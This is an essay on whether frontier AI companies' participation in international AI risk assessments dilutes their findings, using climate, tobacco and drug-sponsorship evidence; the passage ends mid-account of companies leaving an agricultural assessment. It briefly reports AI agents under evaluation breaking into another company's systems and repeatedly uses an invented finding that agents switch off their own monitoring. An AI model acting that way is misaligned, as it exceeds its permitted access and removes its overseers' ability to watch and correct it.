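# Does including frontier developers in international AI risk assessments dilute their conclusions?

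## The reports, the companies and the roles companies can play

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research and tell policymakers what it shows and how certain the findings are. Governments commission these reports when a decision depends on technical evidence that few officials can evaluate themselves. Such reports have covered climate change since 1990 and advanced AI since 2024. Two international assessments now cover AI, and the people who run them have to decide what role to give the companies that build the most capable systems.

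An assessment differs from research, from a technical standard and from a law. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2024) judges what other scientists have published, and runs no models and takes no measurements of its own. If the subject were a test of whether an AI model can help someone break into a computer network, a research team would design the test and run it. An assessment team would read all the studies of that kind and might conclude that such tests miss some dangerous abilities. A standards body would fix one way of running the test so that laboratories can compare results, and a legislature could forbid the sale of any model that fails. Because an assessment compels nobody, it has an effect only if people believe it and act on it, so the choice of who takes part matters a good deal.

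### The two AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report began at the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned it with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They had full discretion over its content and were not asked to recommend policies. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and dropped subjects such as copyright and privacy that the first edition had covered.

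The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has a wider remit and a more formal basis. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They publish an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel published its first report in July 2026, and its *Preliminary Report* page lists the next annual report for May 2027. The terms bar UN employees from sitting on the Panel but not employees of AI companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members whose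 main post is at a large US technology firm.

### Why the companies matter

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models.

These companies hold evidence that nobody else has. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that only developers have a full view of the systems they build, that they largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The Panel's first thematic brief covered a case of this kind, in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

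Developers can also act on an assessment's findings. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to figures the Panel cites, so those firms make many decisions about safeguards and when to release a model.

Frontier developers also have money at stake. They have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Official concern about a model can abruptly stop its sale. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). An authoritative finding that a class of models is dangerous would make such orders easier to justify.

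A company facing a lawsuit would care a great deal about what a report emphasizes, down to the choice of verb. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief on the Hugging Face breach treated it mainly as a failure of the model and too little as a failure of corporate oversight. They cite, for example, the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a system for storing software packages). Their criticism concerns emphasis, since the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

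### Candor, dilution and buy-in

Candor means stating what the evidence supports as strongly and exactly as it supports it, whether or not the conclusion is welcome. An interested party is any person, company or government that stands to gain or lose by what the assessment concludes. A conclusion is diluted if it is weaker, vaguer or narrower than the evidence supports because an interested party took part. A cautious conclusion drawn from thin evidence is candid, while a timid one that academics wrote with no company or government involved is flawed but not diluted. Interested parties can also exaggerate, which is a lapse of candor but not dilution. For example, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that startling stories of misbehaving agents serve to hype the models.

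Buy-in is acceptance of a report's findings by those whose cooperation is needed to act on them. Pouget and colleagues describe how seeking it can conflict with candor. Scientific rigor alone does not win political acceptance. Involving policymakers in the drafting helps, but their interests can then slow the work and dilute the findings. Pouget and colleagues were writing about governments, but involving companies presents the same trade-off.

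Two further terms describe the participants in an assessment. The IPCC (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organization. An engineer with shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest, even if the engineer is open-minded. The IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, defines bias as a point of view "strongly held regarding a particular issue or set of issues". A professor who has argued for a decade that machines will escape human control has a bias, but may have no financial stake in the answer.

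Organizers usually handle bias by balancing the team, for example by pairing the professor with a skeptic. Balance helps much less with a conflict of interest, because an engineer from a rival developer may well share the first engineer's interest in light regulation. For conflicts of interest, organizers usually rely on disclosure, exclusion and recusal (withdrawing from a discussion or decision in which one has a conflict).

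### Five roles for a company

How far a company can dilute a conclusion depends on what the organizers allow it to do. In roughly increasing order of power, it can supply evidence, review drafts, provide authors, veto wording, or publicly endorse the result. To illustrate the differences, suppose the full evidence supports this invented finding: "In tests at four companies, AI agents switched off their own monitoring in 6% of long tasks, and no current safeguard reliably prevents this."

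A company that supplies evidence, such as test results, incident logs or access to a model, influences what the writers can know even if it writes none of the report. If companies shared results only from short tasks, in which their agents behaved well, the writers might conclude that "evidence of agents interfering with monitoring remains limited". That would be an honest and fair summary of the evidence they had, and readers could not tell from the text that anything was missing. Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could affect which data companies choose to share.

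A reviewer comments on a draft, and the writers decide what to do about the comments. The company might point out that two of the four sets of tests used instructions that invited the agents to tamper with monitoring. If that is true, the writers should add it to make the sentence more exact. The company might also ask them to drop the 6% as "misleading", but they can refuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers.

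Authors draft the text, so a company employee in this role could write from the start that "agents have occasionally interfered with monitoring under test conditions". This wording omits the figure and the point about safeguards, and outsiders would have no stronger early draft to compare it with. Co-authors can object, but they may defer to the one colleague who has worked on such systems from the inside.

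Under a unanimity rule, a text passes only if no participant objects, so every participant has a veto and can block a sentence until it changes. The company might accept the 6% figure but object to "no current safeguard reliably prevents this" until it reads "safeguards vary in effectiveness". Writers who expect that objection may soften the sentence in advance.

An endorser puts its name to the finished report. Organizers might want a developer's signature because a developer that had signed a report containing the 6% finding would struggle to deny it later in front of a regulator. They might also drop sentences to get the signature, and the company can bargain over the whole report at once. Endorsement belongs at the top of the order only when organizers are willing to bargain like this. A company that can only sign or decline a final text has less influence on the wording than any author.

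One report can mix these roles. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested keeping people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. An industry advisory council would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft, and it could add footnotes to the report if its members agreed unanimously. A footnote lets companies put their objection next to the 6% sentence without changing it. The General Assembly chose a simpler structure, a single panel of 40.

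### Three older bodies

Most of the evidence on how these roles work comes from outside AI. IPCC authors assess published climate research in long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers, which is the part that most governments and journalists read. Governments approve that summary line by line (IPCC, *Preparing Reports*). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, on how to replace those substances. Its assessors have included engineers from companies that made or used them. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups that classify substances by the evidence that they cause cancer. IARC bars experts with a conflicting financial interest from taking part in the classification.

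The main limit of the comparison is that governments hold the veto in the IPCC. A company that dislikes a sentence has to persuade a government to fight it, or have an employee among the authors. The authors in turn decide whether the changes governments propose are scientifically correct, according to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. The climate record can therefore show what happens to wording when states with an interest in the outcome can block it, but it gives only indirect evidence about a frontier developer with the same power. Neither AI assessment has given any company that power.

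A smaller difference is that much of the current data on frontier AI is proprietary, whereas official assessments, as Pouget and colleagues note, have typically relied on peer-reviewed literature and data from member states. An AI company that supplies evidence is therefore in a stronger position than most companies would be if they did so in climate science.

### The case for and against

The case for including developers is that an assessment without them can be out of date or wrong, even if it is independent. A report confined to peer-reviewed research leaves out the most current information, which companies hold. Morse and colleagues credit industry professionals with "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and expect them to share more of it through regular meetings than through occasional requests. Some of that knowledge is unwritten. The IAP, a global network of science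 academies, observes that the most competent experts often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that the same positions may give a panel insight it needs. Developers will also have to carry out many of the remedies, and a company whose own staff have checked a finding will find it harder to dismiss.

The case against including developers is that an assessment has little to offer except its credibility. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, writing in July 2026, argued that without independence the UN AI Panel would be hard to tell apart from the interest groups already lobbying on AI. They found no published declarations of individual members' interests. They also noted that the Panel warned about developers' self-assessment but relied heavily on developer-produced evidence for its own claims about AI capabilities. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Oweke mentions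 that some of the firms employing Panel members have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavorable research. The IAP is sympathetic to experts with conflicts of interest, but it accepts that an allegation of conflict can undermine a report however competent its panel is. Developers can supply data and correct errors in a draft without writing or approving any of the report. Their knowledge is a good reason to give them those two roles, but a much weaker reason to make them authors or let them block a sentence.

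## How to tell whether a conclusion has been diluted

To show that a conclusion was diluted, critics must prove that its wording is weaker than the evidence supports and that an interested party helped cause the gap. They tend to prove one and assume the other, either quoting an overly cautious sentence and pointing to a company on the author list, or documenting a company's pressure without asking whether the evidence supported the wording it wanted. Readers can seldom settle either question from the finished report alone. They have to compare it with earlier drafts, the chapters behind the summary, another body's answer to the same question, or later events, where these are available.

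### Six forms of dilution

Dilution of the earlier invented finding, that agents switched off their monitoring in 6% of long tasks and no safeguard reliably prevents it, could take any of these forms:

- Deletion: the writers keep the 6% and cut the clause about safeguards.
- Added qualifiers: "some early evidence suggests that, under certain conditions, agents may switch off monitoring." Each qualifier may be true, which makes it hard to oppose in a meeting.
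- Vaguer wording: "6% of long tasks" becomes "occasionally", which is no use to a regulator deciding whether to require outside monitoring.
- Burying: the sentence survives intact on page 140, among a dozen reassuring results, and never reaches the summary.
- Omission from the outline: the team agrees at the start to cover only misuse by people, so nobody writes about agents that interfere with monitoring.
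- Low forecasts: the writers expect the rate to stay below 10% for two years, although the trend points to 20%.

Most of these changes also occur in honest editing, since a qualifier can make a finding more precise. Readers therefore cannot tell from the form of a change whether it diluted the conclusion.

### Comparing drafts with the final text

In 1997 the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review the risk factors for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a baby. Legal settlements later opened 40 million pages of tobacco company documents to the public. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) draws on a search of those documents and compares two drafts of Sullivan's review with the published article.

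Sullivan concluded in a first draft that smoking during pregnancy and exposure to smoke after birth were independent risk factors. Philip Morris executives then sent comments and met with Sullivan. The published version stressed smoking in pregnancy and described the effect of smoke after birth as "less well established". To support this change, Sullivan added an earlier review that the company had also funded and a study that found no effect but was too small to rule one out. California's environmental agency had listed both as independent risk factors in 1997, so the weaker wording departed from an official assessment of the evidence. Sullivan and a co-author disclosed the company's funding but not that its executives had helped shape the text. Other researchers had cited the review at least 19 times by 2004.

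The researchers had the original conclusion, the company's comments and the revised conclusion, which is about as close to proof of dilution as anyone is likely to get. Drafts alone would have shown that the wording changed, but not who wanted the change. Even a complete record doesn't show whether a change was correct, because a company that catches a real error also leaves a comment and a revision. Judging that requires reading the underlying science.

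Comparing drafts also can't detect softening that happened before the author wrote the sentence down, and outsiders can only do it if they can get the drafts. Scholars have counted the changes governments make to IPCC summaries, but the SIDS drafts came out only through litigation. Organizers of an AI assessment could make the comparison routine by keeping dated drafts and comments and publishing them with the report.

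### Comparing the summary with the chapters

Anyone with the published report can make this comparison. IPCC authors attach standard terms to many findings. Confidence terms have five levels, from very low to very high, and likelihood terms have stated probabilities, such as 66% to 100% for "likely". *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 of these terms in the physical science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the 136 confidence terms were medium or lower. The paper called the tone "remarkably conservative" compared with the scientific consensus that people are changing the climate.

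Their figures, however, show little sign that the summary was weaker than the text it summarized. Average confidence was 3.3 on a five-point scale in the summary, and between 3.1 and 3.5 in the technical summary and the chapters. If government approval had reduced certainty throughout the summary, its average should have been lower.

The count is limited evidence for or against dilution, for two reasons. An average doesn't compare individual findings, so governments could have removed one very strong statement and one very weak one without changing it. The count also leaves out the firmest statements, such as "Warming of the climate system is unequivocal", because the IPCC lets authors state findings with overwhelming support as fact, without a confidence term. The 59% therefore makes the summary look more hesitant than it was.

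Comparing each conclusion with the particular results that support it is more informative. Researchers have done this for medical studies, where the results section corresponds to the chapters. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Six of those papers examined whether a study's conclusions agreed with its results. Agreement was about 17% less common in the sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

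A mismatch of this kind shows that the conclusion is weaker or more optimistic than the results it summarizes. It does not show who caused the mismatch, which may come only from shortening, since a summary has to leave out most of a long report. The comparison also misses any defect that the chapters share. If the outline excluded a subject, or a company withheld its worst test results, the summary and the chapters will still agree.

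### Comparing two bodies on the same question

A more independent check is to compare the conclusion with that of a second team that answered the same question without the interested party. The most lopsided result again comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 reviews. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39. The odds of reaching that conclusion were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors as for others. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16 to 477, but even the low end is a very large difference.

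Later evidence has settled who was right in the debate Barnes and Bero studied, an advantage that someone judging AI reports will usually lack. We also can't tell from their numbers whether tobacco companies changed authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the harm. That distinction matters less than it seems for someone choosing an author team, because the author is biased either way.

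Ordinary commercial interests have a much smaller measured effect. In the studies that Lundh and colleagues pooled, sponsored trials were 27% more likely than others to report favorable results on how well a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Differences in the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well on randomization, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). Part of the gap may exist because companies sponsor products that they have good reason to expect will work. Still, an assessment team that screens developers' studies with a standard checklist should not expect it to detect sponsorship bias.

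Those figures describe single studies, whereas a panel writes an assessment. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) offers a closer comparison. It reviewed 21 studies of medical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews to see whether financial conflicts of interest were associated with recommending a drug or device.

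| Type of document | Risk ratio for a favorable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Every separate interval includes 1. Only the combined interval excludes it, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance. Fifteen of the 21 studies also compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as covering different drugs for different patients. The effect on panels is most likely modest, but the data do not rule out a negligible one.

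Some studies find no sign that conflicts of interest affect conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* examined votes within the committee that wrote Japan's gout guideline, which avoids the problem of comparing different documents. On one question, 17 of the 18 members without conflicts voted for drug treatment, as did seven of the eight with conflicts. On another, all eight conflicted members voted against the drug, while two of the other 18 voted for it. Eight people are too few to support a strong conclusion, and members who deliberate together may converge before they vote. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a diluted conclusion from a list of members'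 employers.

Two bodies can disagree for reasons other than dilution. They may have asked different questions or included different studies, which complicates the long dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Agreement can also mislead, because both bodies may have relied on the same biased research.

That last possibility is plausible for AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, but took no position on whether the conflicts did any damage. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that the citation impact of industry-funded papers was growing and that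 those papers were more insular in what they cited. A team that starts with the most-cited work will therefore read a good deal of company-funded research first.

Scholars who study social media also depend on companies for data, and their ties to those companies are often invisible to readers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment involving Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but readers could identify one from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Including editors and an estimate for anonymous reviewers raised the share of papers with some industry tie to about 80%. The reviewer estimate is shaky because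 it extrapolates from 82 named reviewers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. They did not test whether the tied papers reached findings more favorable to the companies. They also could not tell whether companies steered researchers toward the first subject or picked researchers who already preferred it. Either way, the literature can have a gap before an assessment team writes its outline, and two teams that read it independently will both miss the same thing.

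### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Comparing an assessment's projections with later events can help show whether its conclusions were diluted, without relying on anyone's draft or reading list. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) gathered earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature forecasts were more accurate, and some projections were too high. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. Overall, Brysse and colleagues found that later IPCC assessments were either about right or too low, and they called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

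They also traced how one low forecast came about. Before the 2007 report, satellites and field teams had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC authors no longer trusted those models but had no agreed replacement. They calculated what they could, assumed that ice would flow into the sea at a roughly constant rate, and left out any rapid acceleration. The report forecast a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two meters. Several of the IPCC authors told interviewers that their forecast was the best judgment available at the time.

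A 2019 post on RealClimate, a climate science blog, disputes the explanation. Its author was "unconvinced" that scientists avoid drama and thought the examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The ice-sheet case fits that account at least as well, since the authors dropped the part they could not calculate. The cause makes little difference to the reader of a forecast. AI assessors face the same temptation to leave out plausible risks that nobody has a good way to measure.

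A run of forecasts that turn out too low shows that an assessment understated something. A single miss may be bad luck, and even a long run is not evidence of who was responsible. Climate forecasts also take decades to check. AI changes faster, so a forecast of what agents will be able to do may be testable by the next annual report. Forecasts of harm are harder to score, because a warning that leads companies to add safeguards will look exaggerated if the safeguards work.

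### Caution with no company in the room

The IPCC's sea-level team produced that low number without any company members, and Brysse and colleagues argue that much of the caution comes from scientific culture. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever makes a new claim, and conventional statistical methods are designed more to avoid false alarms than to avoid missed effects. Their best evidence is a dispute in which no industry had a financial stake. When some geologists proposed that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, others resisted partly because the idea seemed too sensational.

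Bad experiences reinforce the habit. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised not to issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about future climate were often worse than what the IPCC published.

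Interested parties can exploit this caution from outside. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe "seepage", in which repeated accusations of alarmism make scientists hedge more, and the accusers then cite the hedging as proof of doubt. Keeping companies off the author team does not prevent this. A company tie also doesn't guarantee timid conclusions. Brysse and colleagues did some of their work with money from a program partly funded by the oil company BP, yet they reached a conclusion that an oil company would be unlikely to want.

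A cautious report with company authors is therefore weak evidence of dilution. The report should be compared with what the same team would have written without them, which nobody can observe directly. A hypothetical example can at least show the arithmetic on its own.

### One employee among ten authors

In a hypothetical assessment, nine authors estimate the probability of some harm at 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 percent. A developer's employee then joins and estimates 1 percent. Nobody changes their estimate, and each author will accept the statement "at least X percent" as long as X is no higher than their own estimate.

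| What the report prints | Nine authors | With the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The median (middle) estimate | 10% | 9.5% |
| The highest "at least" figure that everyone accepts | 5% | 1% |
| The highest "at least" figure that all but one accept | 6% | 5% |

The panel's decision rule affects the conclusion more than whether the developer's employee is included. If the report gives the median estimate, the employee shifts it by half a percentage point, and even an answer of 0.001 percent would have shifted it no further. If the panel must agree unanimously, the same employee lowers the conclusion from "at least 5 percent" to "at least 1 percent". If the text can pass despite one objection, the conclusion returns to "at least 5 percent".

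Requiring all authors to agree weakens the conclusion even before the employee joins. Nine independent authors can then publish only "at least 5 percent", even though half or more of them think the figure is 10 percent or higher. The statement is true, but a minister who reads it may well plan for 5 percent.

The effect of adding more developer employees depends on the decision rule. In a team of twelve, three employees at 1 percent would pull the median down to 8.5 percent. Under unanimity, three would have no more effect than one, because one could already block the text. Under the all-but-one rule, two of the three could still block it.

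Authors on real teams talk to each other, so the employee's seat could matter more than it does in this example. If the employee persuaded each of the other nine to lower their estimate by a fifth, the median would fall to 7.6, mostly because of the persuasion rather than the employee's own estimate. That would be a correction if the employee had shown that the key test was faulty, but it might be dilution if the employee had persuaded them by hinting at confidential data that nobody else could check.

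Self-censorship would be harder to spot. An author who privately puts a risk at 15 percent might write 10 percent to avoid a week of argument with the employee, and comparing drafts would not reveal it. Organizers could catch some of this by collecting estimates privately before the team first meets and again at the end, then asking anyone whose estimate changed to explain why.

The arithmetic also doesn't show who is right. The employee may have seen internal results that justify 1 percent, in which case the median of 9.5 percent is too high because the others lacked that information. An employee who has seen alarming results could just as easily push the estimate up.

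## What a developer's agreement adds to a report

Organizers who ask a developer to sign a report usually hope that readers will find the conclusions more believable, the company will be more likely to act on them, and critics will find them harder to dismiss. If the organizers soften the text to get the signature, the report becomes less candid, which can cancel the gain in believability.

### Why an unwelcome admission is believable

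A company would probably call its own product safe whether or not it was, so the claim is weak evidence. But calling the product dangerous could lead to lost sales, lawsuits and regulation, so a company has little reason to do so unless the statement is true.

Suppose a report contains the invented warning from earlier, that no current safeguard reliably prevents AI agents from switching off their monitoring. A reader thinks the warning is as likely to be true as false. The developer's staff have seen internal tests and know whether it is true. They would sign it 40% of the time if it is true, because the company's lawyers would often stop them, and 2% of the time if it is false.

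Out of 1,000 warnings like this one, 500 would be true. The staff would sign 200 of the true warnings and 10 of the false ones. So 200 of the 210 signed warnings would be true, and a signature should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 95%. The staff would refuse to sign the other 790, of which 300 would be true, so a refusal should lower the reader's confidence only to 38%. Organizers may fear a refusal more than they should, since a company with money at stake would often decline to sign a true warning.

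The table varies these invented numbers. In each row the reader starts out 50% confident that the original, strong warning is true, and the last two columns give the reader's updated confidence.

| What the staff are asked to sign | Would sign if the warning is true | Would sign if it is false | Confidence after a signature | Confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong warning | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
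| A partly softened text | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| A text soft enough to sign either way | 100% | 100% | 50% | No refusals |
| The strong warning, when alarm helps the company | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |

In the third row, the text might read "safeguards vary in effectiveness". The company's name still appears on the report, but that gives a reader no evidence about whether the strong warning is true.

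Companies and their critics do sometimes agree on text this weak. GMWatch's *Nature on IAASTD and bangmfood*, a repost of an item from the journal *Nature*, describes a consensus between multinationals and environmentalists that African countries could not do without new agricultural technologies and that all such technologies needed appropriate safeguards. The item praised the collaboration but called the result a "seemingly obvious statement". Reaching it may have helped the two sides work together, but it gave outsiders little reason to change their minds about genetically modified crops.

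The last row covers a company that gains from alarm, which makes its signature weaker evidence. A startling warning can advertise how powerful the company's model is, as Tucker, Dignum and Ericson pointed out, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than the company itself.

For a developer's agreement to add much, the signers also have to know something that readers don't, and their signatures have to commit the company. A policy director who has never seen the test results adds little. Members of the UN AI Panel serve in their personal capacity, so an employer could disown a conclusion that its employee helped write.

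Even a well-informed developer's signature adds little to a finding that the published evidence already supports. A reader who was 90% confident in the finding would become about 99% confident. Endorsement is most useful for findings that outsiders can't check, and organizers should be especially reluctant to bargain over the wording of those findings.

### The economics of biased advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows the facts, wants a different decision than the listener does, and can lie without penalty.

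To apply their model here, suppose a risk has a severity between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the severity. The developer knows the severity and always wants rules 10 points laxer. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report a severity of 80 as 70. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be worthless.

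A vaguer statement can still be believable. With a gap of 10 points, the developer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The regulator sets the strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 35 for the first message and 85 for the second. A developer that knows the severity is 75 would prefer a strictness of 65. It does best by truthfully reporting "above 70", because 85 is closer to 65 than 35 is. If the gap shrinks to 5 points, three messages are possible. At 25 points or more, the regulator should ignore the developer.

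So a developer may use vague language because a skeptical listener wouldn't believe anything more precise, not because it is being evasive. This result assumes that lying has no consequences for the speaker. That is nearly true of a private assurance to a report's authors, but a court or regulator can later hold a public signature against the company. The authors don't have to take the developer's word for test results they can check themselves.

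Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) explains why a decision maker might prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one. Suppose a minister will restrict a model only if at least 90% sure that the warning is true, and is 50% sure at the start. A neutral expert would issue the warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's advice would therefore leave the minister either 80% or 20% sure, and the minister would do nothing in either case. The developer's signature would raise the minister's confidence to 95%, which is enough to act.

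A more cautious minister, who would restrict the model at anything above 30%, gains nothing from asking the developer, because the probability is above 30% whether the developer signs (95%) or refuses (38%). Only the neutral expert's reassurance, which lowers the probability to 20%, would change the decision. In Calvert's analysis, an adviser who shares the decision maker's leaning can be the most useful one, because advice against that leaning is such strong evidence. A developer's endorsement is therefore most useful to governments that are reluctant to regulate.

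### Do companies act on what they endorse?

There is little evidence that endorsing an assessment changes what a company does. A good test would compare companies that endorsed a report with similar companies that did not, and follow both for several years. No such comparison seems to exist. Chemical companies did help to replace ozone-depleting substances, but they also had a treaty to comply with.

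Governments have taken part in international assessments for longer than developers have, and the US record is not encouraging. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States attended every IPCC plenary, where governments make the panel's decisions, from the panel's founding in 1988 until March 2025. During those years, US climate policy changed direction repeatedly. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions in 1998, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The country joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered it out again.

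The United States took part in approving IPCC reports for decades, but this did not commit later administrations to act on the findings, though American policy might have been even weaker without the IPCC. A company's endorsement could also lapse after a change of chief executive or a bad financial year.

The United States then abandoned the IPCC itself. US officials missed its plenaries in Hangzhou in March 2025 and in Lima that October. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to leave the IPCC and 65 other bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives the same reason for leaving all 66, that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". It doesn't dispute any finding about the climate. The accompanying fact sheet described many of the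 bodies as promoting "radical climate policies" and programs that conflict with US sovereignty, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

In a statement carried by The Media Line's *US State Department Announces Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations*, officials said the US would no longer give "the legitimizing weight of our participation" to institutions that conflict with its interests. They evidently agreed that taking part in an assessment gives it authority, and they saw that as a reason to stop participating.

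The IPCC lost the United States as a major funder. Carbon Brief calculates that the country had provided roughly $67 million, about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017. The panel kept many American scientists, and 55 authors with US affiliations are working on the next set of reports. That work can continue, and the US government will have no say in the reports' wording.

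A participant who stays and can withhold consent may delay a report more than one who leaves. In October 2026, the governments that had stayed in the IPCC failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the loudest in asking to publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026) reported that the deadlock continued into December, even after governments settled a separate dispute over the budget.

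### When companies walked out

The most relevant test of whether company backing makes a report harder to dismiss is the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which aimed to do for hunger and poverty what the IPCC had done for climate change. It was a four-year, $10 million project with about 4,000 writers and reviewers, according to the Nature editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008). Participants came from governments, UN agencies, farmers' groups, campaign groups and industry. The biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta took part from the start. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist, was an original author of the text on biotechnology, according to a co-author's account in GMWatch's *The row over the IAASTD report*.

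According to GMWatch's *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, Monsanto and Syngenta resigned from the assessment in October 2007, and the news became widely known the following January. BASF, a chemical company that also developed GM crops, left too, Adam (2008) reported in *The Guardian*. The companies gave no public reasons at first. A spokesman for their trade association, CropLife International, told *Nature* that its members could not get industry perspectives into the drafts, including the view that biotechnology is key to reducing poverty and hunger.

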